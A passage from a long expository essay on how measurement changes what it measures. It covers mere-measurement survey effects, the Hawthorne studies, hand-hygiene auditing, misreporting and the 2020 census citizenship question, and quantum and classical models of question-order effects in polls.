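It is less certain that the average effect is above zero. Miles and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when trials that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that do not. In six trials, with about 59,000 participants in total, the researchers had preregistered their plans, committing to an outcome and a method before seeing the data. These trials had an average effect of −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 in the other 37.

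Two-thirds of the people in the preregistered trials came from one study of bowel cancer screening in Scotland, by Ronan O'Carroll and colleagues. They sent nearly 20,000 people a letter announcing the screening, along with a questionnaire on topics including disgust and how much people would regret not taking part. A similar number got only the letter. The questionnaire made no detectable difference to how many people completed the screening.

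Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small and inconsistent. The 22 trials they rated least prone to bias support this, with an average effect of 0.07. The preregistered trials also covered particular behaviours, including drinking, organ donation and safer sex, which may partly explain why their results differed. Even so, an effect that vanishes in preregistered trials deserves suspicion, because preregistration guards against choosing the most flattering outcome afterwards. The effect also varied a lot between behaviours, averaging 0.21 for physical activity and 0.50 for flossing, though the flossing figure comes from only 157 people. For someone planning a study, the results for similar questions and similar behaviour are probably a better guide than the overall average of 0.06.

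A more recent review, *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025), gave a much larger estimate. It looked for evidence about questionnaires in which patients describe their own health. Across 13 comparisons from seven studies, patients who had answered questions were 1.17 times as likely to show the outcome as those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.30). An effect of that size would raise attendance at a check-up from 40% to about 47%.

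That probably overestimates the effect of a questionnaire by itself. The review covered only nine articles and did not include O'Carroll's large screening trial. In one of the nine, patients also wore a device that recorded their movements, and in another the questionnaire came with an exercise meant to motivate them. One measured how patients rated the impact of an illness rather than anything they did. The flu trial, also among the nine, had a ratio of only 1.03. Long and colleagues found that the results varied more than chance would explain, so no single number describes them well.

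### Retirement savings and weekly journals

In health research, the answer people consider respectable is usually obvious, and most of the effects go in that direction. Savings are a useful contrast. *Can Survey Participation Alter Saving Behavior?* (de Bresser, University of Groningen, 2014) presented work that Thomas Crossley, de Bresser and colleagues published in 2017. The researchers used a Dutch internet panel whose organisers had randomly chosen some households to answer detailed questions about their spending and retirement needs. They then looked up the households' wealth in official records.

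In one study, households that answered questions about retirement reduced their saving rate, excluding housing, by 3.5 percentage points, a large change given that the average rate was only 1.5%. The researchers suggest that the questions may have drawn people's attention to how much less they would spend on housing once they had retired. If so, anyone who assumed that questions always make people more prudent would have corrected the data in the wrong direction. Because this is a single study and saving rates vary a great deal between households, the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

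Frequent questions, even about private matters, can also have little effect. William Axinn, Elyse Jennings and Mick Couper, in *Response of Sensitive Behaviors to Frequent Measurement* (2015), randomly assigned people to complete a weekly journal for a year or no journal at all, and found few effects on behaviour. Miles and colleagues include a very similar trial, possibly the same one, by Jennifer Barber and others. In that trial, 92 American women aged 18 to 20 answered questions about pregnancy and contraception every week for a year, while 94 answered them only at the beginning and the end.

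These results are evidence against large effects. With fewer than 200 women, however, the 95% confidence interval around a difference extends about 0.29 standard deviations either way, so an effect of 0.06 or even 0.2 could easily go unnoticed. The outcomes were also self-reported, so an opposite change in what the women were willing to report could in principle mask a change in behaviour.

It is not obvious why these journals had a different effect from the fortnightly interviews in Kenya, since both involved repeated questions about health. Young women may already think about contraception without a weekly reminder, while mothers may not think about the germs in a jar of clear water. Or an interviewer in the home may influence people more than a short journal does. Nobody has run an experiment that varies both the topic and the method of asking.

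### Being watched

The best-known example of people changing their behaviour because they are being studied comes from the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, researchers varied the lighting there to see how it affected production. According to a story later repeated in textbooks, output rose whether they made the lights brighter or dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention. From 1927 the researchers also watched a small group of women assembling relays in a separate room while changing their rest breaks, hours and pay. Output tended to rise over the next few years. "Hawthorne effect" now usually means a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being studied.

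The original data support this story poorly. Steven Levitt and John List recovered the records of the lighting experiments, which many people had believed lost, and analysed them in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011). The experimenters always changed the lighting on a Sunday. Output was higher on the Monday than on the Saturday before, but it also rose on Mondays when nobody had changed the lighting. Levitt and List found only hints of a subtler effect, such as a stronger response to the experimenters' changes in lighting than to natural changes in daylight.

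The relay experiment had no proper comparison group, and too much changed at once. The managers replaced two of the five women early on, partly for talking too much, and the Depression later gave the women reason to fear for their jobs. In 1978 Richard Franke and James Kaul attributed most of the variation in output to such factors, including stricter discipline. Their statistical model had few observations and many possible explanations, so it doesn't settle what raised output, but it does show that there are several plausible explanations besides attention from researchers.

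Hospitals provide better evidence that being watched changes behaviour. They often send auditors to the wards to count how often staff clean their hands when they are supposed to. In 2014 Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues published a study of a Canadian hospital where an electronic system recorded each use of the soap and gel dispensers and the auditors' locations. Staff used hallway dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight. The dispensers within sight had averaged 1.07 uses an hour in earlier weeks.

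Even if the auditors visited busy places at busy times, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate at the same dispensers was only 1.50 in the minutes before they arrived. The researchers found no significant change inside patients' rooms. Dispensers record how often staff clean their hands but not how often they should, so these figures cannot be converted directly into compliance rates.

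Even an auditor who counted perfectly would record only Y(1), hygiene under observation. If the hospital published that count as its normal standard of hygiene, it would mislead patients, who depend on what staff do when nobody is looking.

### Why asking changes behaviour

Researchers have proposed many explanations. A question may draw a person's attention to something they had neglected, or give them new information, such as that a product exists. Someone who says they will do something may feel committed to doing it. Someone who regularly has to report on a habit may start to monitor it. People may also fear being judged by whoever is asking or watching.

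Commitment cannot fully explain why surveys change behaviour. Neither the Philippine insurance surveys nor Treurniet's survey of farmers asked people what they intended to do, so nobody had a stated intention to live up to, yet people's purchases changed. Commitment may still matter when a survey does ask about intentions. Spangenberg and colleagues describe experiments by Anneleen van Kerckhove and others in which a question about intentions changed people's choices more than a question about attitudes did, and for longer.

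A related idea is that people feel uncomfortable when a question reminds them of a standard they have failed to meet, and change their behaviour to relieve the discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. In its favour, some experiments found larger effects for behaviour with stronger social norms. But when Gavan Fitzsimons and colleagues asked people about vices such as skipping class and drinking, those who answered did these things more often than a control group. If the questions had worked by causing discomfort, they should have reduced these behaviours.

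Explanations based on attention also differ. Morwitz and Fitzsimons asked people a general question about whether they intended to buy candy bars. Afterwards, people more often chose bars they already liked and less often chose ones they disliked, as if the question had brought existing attitudes to mind. Chris Janiszewski and Elise Chandon proposed instead that answering makes a similar decision feel easier later. In their experiment with new brands of ice cream, a question about one brand affected people's choices, but questions about two brands, or about ice cream in general, did not.

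Spangenberg and colleagues know of three experiments that directly compared theories of why questions change behaviour. All three found evidence against the idea that questions work by bringing attitudes to mind, but each supported a different alternative. The reviewers think that several mechanisms may operate together, and that there may be no single explanation. This seems likely, given how much the questions and behaviours differ.

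New information probably explains little in the field experiments, though it is hard to rule out completely. Nearly nine in ten of the farmers Treurniet surveyed had already heard of aflatoxin. Only about one in ten had heard of Aflasafe, so the survey told most of them that it existed, but the project offered training about it to every group. Treurniet thinks attention may explain the result, but cannot rule out that farmers took the questions as a hint about what the researchers wanted, or that they felt observed. The case for attention is stronger in the Philippines, where the interviewers never returned and insurance was such a tiny part of a long survey that households would have had trouble guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

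The experiment in Kenya cannot show which part of the fortnightly interviews changed mothers' behaviour. Each visit reminded a mother about diarrhoea, gave her a reason to keep track of it, and let her know that someone would soon ask again. Because the experiment varied the number of visits, all three changed together. To separate them, researchers could send some households a reminder without any questions, and ask others to keep a private record that nobody would collect.

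In the hospital, fear of judgement is the most natural explanation, because the change began when the auditor arrived and was limited to places the auditor could see. Seeing an auditor could also act as a reminder, but a reminder should have at least a small effect in the next corridor.

The remedy depends on why measurement changes behaviour. If staff act differently because someone is watching, replacing auditors with electronic counters should remove most of the effect, provided that staff do not come to fear the counters as well. Removing the observer would not help with a survey about insurance, where households may have forgotten the interviewer and remembered only that someone might fall ill.

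## When measuring changes the answers but not the facts

Some measurements produce misleading data without changing the people measured. Michelson illustrates this with two imaginary telephone surveys. In one, the caller says the survey is for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which deports people from the United States, and asks whether the person is an undocumented immigrant. In the other, the same question comes from a lawyer who wants to know where undocumented immigrants live and offers them free help with becoming citizens. Immigrants have good reason to hide their status from ICE and some reason to reveal it to the lawyer.

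The lawyer's figure is probably closer to the truth, but it could still be wrong. Some immigrants may suspect a trick, and a citizen who wants free legal advice might say yes.

### Lies, blanks and refusals

Someone who wants to hide their immigration status from ICE can lie, skip the question or refuse to take part. Suppose ICE calls 1,000 people, of whom 100 are undocumented. Of those 100, 80 are afraid to say so, and everyone else answers truthfully.

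| What the 80 do | "Yes" answers | Answers to the status question | Estimated share undocumented | People whose age the survey records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say no | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| Skip the question | 20 | 920 | 2.2% | 1,000 |
| Hang up | 20 | 920 | 2.2% | 920 |

The true share is 10%, so all three estimates are far too low. Skipping the question and hanging up lower this estimate by the same amount, but hanging up also removes people from every other result. If the 80 hang up and are younger than average, the population will look too old, even though nobody lied about their age.

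The size of the bias that refusals cause follows from simple arithmetic:

average among those who answer − average for everyone = share who do not answer × (average among those who answer − average among those who do not)

In the example, that is 8% × (2.2% − 100%), or about −7.8 percentage points. Michelson says in a footnote that many people might avoid any survey by ICE, even one about ice cream. By the same formula, their refusals would distort the ice cream results only if they liked different flavours from the people who answered. Researchers often try to compensate by giving more weight to respondents who resemble the missing people, but this helps only if the two groups are also similar in what the survey measures.

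Non-response is reflexive when the topic, the sponsor or the interviewer causes it. A person who is at work when the phone rings is also missing from the sample, but they would be missing whoever had called, so their absence is not a reaction to being measured.

Lies are the hardest of the three to detect. Researchers can count blanks and refusals, but they can't tell a false "no" from a true one without another source to check it against.

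### Who asks, and how

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. In *An Investigation of Interview Method, Threat and Response Distortion* (1976), William Locander, Seymour Sudman and Norman Bradburn questioned people in Chicago who, according to court records, had recently been charged with drunken driving. They randomly assigned each person to a method of questioning. In face-to-face interviews 47% failed to report the charge, compared with 46% by telephone and 54% on a form that people filled in themselves. The groups were too small for the differences between methods to be reliable, but about half the people in each group concealed a charge that was in the court records.

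A later experiment did find that the survey method matters. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau surveyed about 1,000 recent graduates of an American university on successes and embarrassments, such as poor grades, and checked their answers against the university's records. They randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. Graduates reported more embarrassing facts, and reported them more accurately, on the web than to an interviewer, with the automated system in between. Because the records also covered graduates who did not respond, the researchers could separate false answers from differences in who took part.

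The interviewer's identity can have a much larger effect than this when the question concerns the interviewer's own group. In a 1968 survey of Black residents of Detroit, Howard Schuman and Jean Converse varied the race of the interviewer. When the interviewer was white, 35% of respondents said they could trust most white people, compared with 7% when the interviewer was Black. At least one of these figures is a poor guide to what people think in private, but the experiment can't show which, because there is no record of people's trust to check their answers against. Respondents may have been polite to white interviewers, or reluctant to seem naive in front of Black ones.

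People sometimes adjust their answers to suit whoever they guess is sponsoring a poll. Before Nicaragua's 1990 presidential election, most polls put Daniel Ortega, the Sandinista president, ahead of Violeta Chamorro, who went on to win by about 14 percentage points. *Pens and Polls in Nicaragua* (1992), by Katherine Bischoping and Howard Schuman, describes an experiment with about 300 voters shortly before the vote. Interviewers wrote down answers with a Sandinista campaign pen, an opposition campaign pen or a neutral pen. Chamorro led only among voters who saw the opposition pen. The neutral pen produced much the same wrong result as the Sandinista pen, perhaps because many voters assumed that a stranger asking about politics worked for the government.

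Krause (2018) argues in *Possible Effects of Social Science Measuring and Measurements on Persons Measured* that people's answers also depend on who they think will see the results. Somebody taking a personality test for their own benefit may want an accurate score, while a job applicant may want a flattering one. Krause concludes that their scores are not comparable and that averaging them together is of little use.

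### The Hispanic undercount of 2020

The United States census looks like a real version of Michelson's ICE survey. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, ordered the Census Bureau to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 form. The Bureau had opposed such a question in the past. *Questionable?* (Van Hook, 2018) quotes its argument that a fearful population would not cooperate if it saw "any possibility of the information being used against them". After a series of lawsuits, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on the question in June 2019. Ross dropped it a few days later, and it never appeared on the form.

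Michelson nevertheless suspects that talk about the question did harm. The 2023 essay states that after President Donald Trump repeatedly talked about adding it, the Hispanic response rate was "more than three times lower" than in 2010, and that his condemnation of undocumented immigrants was probably one of the causes.

The figures behind this claim are net undercounts, not response rates. Michelson's appendix compares a net undercount of 1.54% of the Hispanic population in 2010 with one of 4.99% in 2020. Both numbers are correct, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) confirms that the increase is statistically significant. But a threefold fall in the response rate, such as from 66% to 22%, would have been far more serious. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (National Academies, 2023) reports that about 66–67% of all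 addresses responded without a visit from a census worker in both 2010 and 2020.

Response rates fell in many Hispanic neighbourhoods. According to an analysis by William O'Hare, cited by the National Academies, the rate dropped by at least 10 percentage points in 20% of mostly Hispanic census tracts (areas of about 4,000 people), compared with about 10% of all tracts. But it also dropped by that much in 23% of low-income tracts, so the decline was not limited to places where people might fear a question about citizenship.

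A net undercount differs from non-response because census workers visit homes that do not respond, and may also ask a neighbour or consult government records. A family that ignores the form can therefore still end up in the count, while a family that returns it may leave someone out. The net figure also depends on mistakes in the other direction, such as counting people twice. The National Academies give the components for the Hispanic population:

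| | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People the census omitted | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Duplicate records | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Other mistaken records | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Records the Bureau filled in statistically | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Net undercount | 1.54% | 4.99% |

The net undercount is approximately the first row minus the sum of the three middle rows. It isn't exact because the middle rows are percentages of the census count, while the first is a percentage of the estimated true population. Omissions rose by about a third, which is serious but much less than a tripling. The net undercount grew faster partly because the Bureau counted fewer people twice. If duplicates had stayed at their 2010 level and nothing else had changed, the net undercount in 2020 would have been about 3.3%, even though the census would have contained more errors.

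The Bureau estimates omissions by surveying a sample of areas again and matching the people it finds to the census. Suppose the census correctly counts 900 people in a district, the second survey finds 800, and 720 appear in both. The second survey found 80% of the people in the census. If it also found 80% of everyone in the district, the population is 800 ÷ 0.8, or 1,000, and the census missed 100.

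The method assumes that being in the census does not make a person more or less likely to be in the survey. Fear of the government would violate that assumption, since people who hide from one government interviewer may well hide from the next. If another 50 people in the district avoided both, the estimate would still be 1,000. The true Hispanic undercount could therefore be larger than 4.99%. The National Academies also judge the 2020 survey to be lower in quality than the previous one.

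### Other possible causes

Much else had changed since 2010. The National Academies report that households began responding on 12 March 2020, the day before the government declared a national emergency over COVID-19. The Bureau stopped all fieldwork on 18 March. Visits to homes that had not responded started late, and the end date moved several times amid further lawsuits until the count closed on 15 October. Illness, moves and missed visits could have increased omissions, particularly in neighbourhoods where fewer people respond on their own.

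Immigrants also had newer reasons to be afraid. In July 2020, during the count, Trump ordered officials to exclude immigrants without legal status from the totals that determine each state's seats in Congress. This could have discouraged people from responding even if nobody had proposed a citizenship question.

The figures for Asian Americans, many of whom are immigrants, don't fit well with a general fear among immigrants. The share the census missed fell from 5.3% to 3.5%, and the Asian population went from no net error in 2010 to an overcount of 2.62%. This is a reason to doubt that the publicity had a large effect on everyone likely to be asked about citizenship. It does not rule out Michelson's explanation, because Latin American immigrants may have felt more threatened than Asian ones.

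### The Bureau's randomised test

In the summer of 2019, the U.S. Census Bureau ran an experiment that came much closer to isolating the effect of a citizenship question than a comparison of two censuses does. It sent invitations to 480,000 addresses across the country. Half, chosen at random, received a form with the question and half received one without it. The *2019 Census Test Report* gives response rates of 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But rates were significantly lower with the question in some places, including tracts where more than 49.1% of residents were Hispanic.

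A neighbourhood is only a rough guide to who lives at a particular address, so Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, linked the addresses in the test to government records to learn about households that never responded. They looked especially at people with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the tax authority issues to people who must pay tax but cannot get a Social Security number. Many ITIN holders have no secure legal status.

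The question reduced the response rate of households with at least one ITIN holder by about 11%, from 27.5% to roughly 24.4%. The relative reduction was 5.7% for households with Latin American-born noncitizens who had Social Security numbers, and 3.4% for those with US-born Hispanics. In a model that included the household characteristics together, only the ITIN households had a significantly larger drop in response than households of US-born non-Hispanic white people.

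These results show how national figures could hide an effect on a vulnerable group. ITIN households were only 2.4% of the sample, so a 3-point fall in their response rate lowers the overall rate by less than a tenth of a point.

Brown and Heggeness also looked at people who started the form. The citizenship question came after the other questions about the first person in the household and before any about the second, and online respondents could not see it until they reached it. With the question included, 54% more online respondents gave up partway through. The gap between the number of people a household said it had and the number it described grew by 36%. Both problems were rare to begin with, but they show that a question asked about one person can reduce the information collected about household members listed later.

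On paper forms, 17.6% of households with a Latin American-born noncitizen who had a Social Security number left at least one citizenship answer blank, compared with 2.8% of white, US-born households. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Demographic Profile of People Who Do Not Respond to the Citizenship Question* (2018) reports that 9.0% of people in Arizona skipped the citizenship question in the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, compared with 2.6% in Vermont. These contrasts are weaker evidence of fear than the randomised comparison, because some households leave more blanks on any form.

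### Larger effects in other studies

Several studies outside the test had suggested much larger effects. Brown and Heggeness report that in a survey by Matthew Barreto, 14.1% of Latinos willing to take part in a census without the question said they would refuse one that included it, as did 5.5% of white respondents. In a survey of mostly Mexican immigrants by Ed Kissam and colleagues, the question reduced the share of undocumented immigrants who expected to take part by 55 percentage points.

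People in these studies said what they would do a year or two later, and earlier research had found that such intentions poorly predict who returns a census form. Telling an interviewer "I would refuse" also lets people object to a policy without consequences. Kissam and colleagues sought out people likely to be afraid, so their figure may fairly describe that group's intentions while being weak evidence about the country as a whole.

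Baum, Dietrich and colleagues randomly assigned whether people in a survey of 9,035 were asked about citizenship (*Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census*). Those who were asked skipped more questions and were less likely to report that members of their household were Hispanic. They might have left Hispanic members off the form or listed them as non-Hispanic. Brown and Heggeness favour the first explanation because they found that the question led some households, including those with ITIN holders, to list fewer people than government records placed at the address.

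### The effect of the publicity

The 2019 test also differed from a real census. It had no advertising campaign and no visits to homes that did not respond, and Ross dropped the question while the test was still running, which may have calmed some people. The test therefore cannot show how many people a census with the question would have missed in the end.

More basically, the test measured the effect of asking the question, while Michelson's claim is about the effect of talking about it. Both halves of the sample had been exposed to the same year of news coverage. In 2019 Robert Santos, who later became director of the Bureau, suggested that the announcement might have led frightened people to ignore both versions of the form. If, say, the publicity had cut a group's response rate from 40% to 28% on both forms, and the question had cut it by another 3 points on the form that included it,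 the test would have shown only the 3 points.

Brown and Heggeness looked for signs of this in the American Community Survey, which already asked about citizenship. The response rate fell by 1.8 percentage points between 2016 and 2017, before Ross's announcement, and had partly recovered by 2019. Among ITIN households it fell every year, but only slightly. Brown and Heggeness consider this weak support, at best, for Santos's suggestion. But comparing these years has the same weakness as comparing 2010 with 2020, because other things changed too. The Bureau stopped following up by telephone in 2017, and parts of the government shut down in 2018 and 2019.

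Nobody could randomly assign households to hear the news about a citizenship question, but in 2020 the Census Bureau could have added a sentence to a random half of its letters saying that the form did not ask about citizenship. If Hispanic households that received the sentence had responded at a higher rate than those that did not, that would have been good evidence that fear of the question was keeping people away. The pandemic could not have caused the difference, because it affected both groups alike.

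## When asking forms an opinion or changes what the question means

A person may form an opinion only when an interviewer asks for it. There may then be no unmeasured value, Y(0), for the answer to match, unlike with immigration status, which stays the same whether or not the person reveals it.

### Opinions before the interview

In 1964 Converse concluded that many voters had no real beliefs on major issues. His evidence came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether electric power and housing should be left to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, but their answers matched about as well over four years as over two. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the answers would have matched less well over the longer gap. Converse inferred that only a minority had firm opinions, and he called the other people's answers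 "non-attitudes".

Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions were recording stable opinions badly, which fits the same pattern. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the survey records it correctly 90% of the time. Two interviews with the same person will then match 82% of the time, because both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. Suppose instead that 64% of people have firm opinions and 36% toss a coin. Their answers will also match 82% of the time, since half the coin-tossers match by chance. A third interview doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because on either assumption 73% of people give the same answer all three times.

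If Achen is right, clearer question wording would reduce the error, e, but if Converse is right, 36% of the people in this example have no opinion for even a better questionnaire to record.

In 1992, Zaller and Feldman proposed instead that people have conflicting thoughts about most issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone might favour public ownership just after paying a large electricity bill, but oppose it after reading about a wasteful ministry. Each answer reflects something the person thinks, but there is no single opinion behind both. Y(0) is then at best a range of possible answers, each with its own probability, and whatever the person heard just before the question affects which one they give.

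### A poll about Clinton and Gore

In a survey, what people have just heard is often the previous question, which researchers can easily vary. In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore, his vice president. It asked half of them about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first.

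*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that Clinton's rating was 50% when his name came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's was 68% when first and 60% when second. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second.

Earlier questions can matter just as much when they are about something broader. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 88% of people who had just rated President George W. Bush said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

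It is hard to say which of Clinton's ratings is right. Pollsters often randomise the order and pool the answers, which would give about 53.5% for Clinton and 64% for Gore. This prevents either order from dominating, but the result averages two situations and doesn't measure what people thought before the call. We can't assume the 50% measures that either, since hearing Clinton's name first may itself have led some people to form a view.

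The combinations of answers are more revealing than the separate ratings. Among the 879 people who said yes or no to both questions, they were:

| Whom people called honest | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |

Asking about Gore first raised the share who trusted both men by about 7 points and lowered the share who trusted neither by about as much. But the share who trusted only one of them barely changed, at 22.1% with Clinton first and 22.5% with Gore first. A theory by Wang and Busemeyer predicts this near-equality.

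### A model borrowed from quantum theory

In quantum physics, measuring one property of a particle can disturb another, so the order of the measurements matters. Physicists have rules for calculating probabilities in such cases, and Wang and Busemeyer apply them to survey answers without the physics. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) state that their research is not about whether the brain is a quantum computer. Wang also thinks such behaviour could arise even if the brain's circuitry obeys only classical physics, according to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014).

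The model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow of length 1. In the simplest version, the arrow lies in a plane with two perpendicular axes, one for "yes" and one for "no" to the Clinton question. Another pair of axes, rotated by some angle, represents the answers about Gore. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. After the person answers, the arrow lies along that answer's axis, and this new position determines the probabilities for the next question.

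Wang and Busemeyer illustrate this with invented numbers. The arrow's shadow has length 0.837 on "yes" for Clinton and 0.979 on "yes" for Gore, so the probabilities are 70% and 96% when each question comes first. The two pairs of axes are 45 degrees apart, so after any answer about one man, the arrow is halfway between "yes" and "no" for the other, and the probability of "yes" is 50%. Gore's 26-point lead disappears when each question comes second, much as his lead in the poll shrank from 18 points to 3.

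In this model, answering a question changes a person's beliefs rather than reporting them. Before answering, the person has only a tendency towards each answer.

The model also implies that the share of people who answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other cannot depend on which question comes first. Researchers can test this without estimating any angles. On the flat sheet, the angle between the two "yes" axes is the same as the angle between the two "no" axes, so the chance that someone's second answer will differ from their first is the same whatever they said first and whichever question came first.

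This also holds in versions of the model with more dimensions. Let P be the operation that projects the arrow onto "yes" for question A, Q the same for question B, and I the operation that leaves the arrow alone. If A comes first, people give mixed answers either by projecting with P and then with I − Q, or with I − P and then with Q. Since projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, the probability of mixed answers depends on

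P(I − Q)P + (I − P)Q(I − P) = P + Q − PQ − QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the probability is the same if B comes first. Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, short for "quantum question":

share with mixed answers when A comes first = share with mixed answers when B comes first.

For Clinton and Gore, the sums are 4.47% + 17.67% = 22.14% and 2.55% + 19.91% = 22.46%. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points, so one poll of this size could easily miss a departure of several points. But the prediction has no adjustable numbers, so the researchers could not have tuned it to fit the data.

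### Testing the equality

Wang and Busemeyer examined three more Gallup polls. The equality held closely for a pair of questions about the politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, and for a pair about racial hostility. It failed badly in a poll on whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. 34% of people gave mixed answers when the question about Rose came first, compared with 19% when the question about Jackson came first.

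Wang and Busemeyer say that their model predicts this failure, because the equality applies only if nothing except answering the first question changes people's beliefs before the second, and the interviewers explained before each question what the player had done wrong. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) argues that if one treats this background information as part of each question, there are again just two questions in a row, and the equality should hold. New facts plausibly affect people differently from a question, but many ordinary questions also contain facts that some people don't know, so Wang and Busemeyer need a rule for deciding in advance which questions are exempt from the equality.

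The main test was much larger. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) used 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and two laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science, 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and the other four were the Gallup polls.

If the equality holds, any rise in the share answering "yes" to A and "no" to B must come with an equal fall in the share answering "no" to A and "yes" to B. Busemeyer and Wang report that these two changes had a correlation of −0.82 across the surveys, and that the points lay close to the predicted line. Question pairs with no order effect satisfy the equality automatically, so most of the evidence comes from the surveys with large order effects. The result is still impressive, because nobody had fitted the prediction to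 the data.

### The same pattern from ordinary probability

Wang and colleagues wrote that no known cognitive constraint could produce the equality. David Kellen and colleagues answered in 2018 with *repeat-choice* models, in which people sometimes repeat their first answer. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* reports that these models can also produce the equality and describe the survey data about as well as the quantum model.

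Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a very simple model of this kind satisfies the equality exactly. Let a and b be the probabilities of "yes" when question A or question B comes first. With probability r, a person repeats their first answer, and otherwise they answer the second question as if it had come first. They can give mixed answers only if they don't repeat, so the probability of mixed answers is

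(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b].

The model produces order effects because repetition moves each second answer closer to the first, even though swapping a and b makes no difference.

This particular model is too simple. It implies that if one question gains from coming second, the other must lose by the same amount, but in the poll about racial hostility both gained. The share of people who thought that many or almost all white people disliked Black people was 42% when that question came first and 54% when it came second. For the reverse question, about Black people disliking white people, the share rose from 46% to 56%. Kang also notes that the model predicts larger order effects for pairs of questions whose ratings differ more when each is asked first, whereas Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.04).

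Other ordinary explanations can work for particular polls, and one comes very close to reproducing the Clinton and Gore results. Suppose that 30 in 100 people have no settled view of either man, so they judge the first one they are asked about and give the same answer for the other. If 15 of them say "yes" when Clinton comes first and 22 do when Gore comes first, then putting Gore first raises the share who trust both by 7 points, lowers the share who trust neither by 7, and leaves the share of mixed answers unchanged.

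The poll about racial hostility needs a different explanation. Most people with mixed answers gave the less hostile answer first and the more hostile one second, whichever group they were asked about first. Perhaps a fixed share of people became more willing to say something harsh once they had shown some restraint, which would also satisfy the equality.

The simplest quantum model does no better than the simplest repeat-choice model. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived stricter equations for the version in which a single axis represents each answer, and found that it failed in most of the data sets they examined. This version predicts that people are equally likely to repeat their first answer on the second question whether that answer was yes or no. But in the Clinton–Gore poll, 92% of those who first called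 Clinton honest also called Gore honest, while only 62% of those who first called Clinton not honest also called Gore not honest. Wang and Busemeyer had always allowed for more dimensions, which avoid this problem but make the model harder to test.

The quantum model also has difficulty when an interviewer returns to the first question. In the example with axes 45 degrees apart, someone who says "yes" about Clinton and then answers the question about Gore has a 50% chance of saying "no" when asked about Clinton again. But real people usually remember what they said a minute ago. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014), by Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues including Busemeyer, showed that the standard quantum model cannot account for both order effects and people reliably repeating their earlier answers.

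Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested the prediction on 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and reported that asking another question in between made the repeated answer uncertain. This result alone doesn't favour the quantum model, because new thoughts could also come to mind between the two answers, as in Zaller and Feldman's account.

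Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, used a broader class of quantum models, in which an answer need not move the arrow all the way onto an axis and can leave a memory behind. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025) also adopted this approach in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, after accepting that the standard rule handles memory poorly. But as Kang points out, some models in the broader class violate the QQ equality. The equality was impressive because the original theory had to predict it, and a theory that can accommodate either result gets less credit when the equality holds.

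Kang also tested the equality on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, but the result was uninformative. For 17 of the 18 pairs of questions asked directly, the model's answers were nearly deterministic, so there was hardly any variation to analyse.

Some proponents conclude that order effects are, as *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* states, "not biases to be corrected away". This seems right for opinions that people form on the spot, since there may be no true rating of Clinton that a pollster could recover by subtracting 7 points. But that is because people construct their answers, which they could do whether or not quantum probability describes the process. The conclusion also doesn't apply to every order effect. If an earlier question makes people more likely to claim that they voted last year, the effect is a bias, because they either voted or did not.

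### Changes in the state, the scale and the concept

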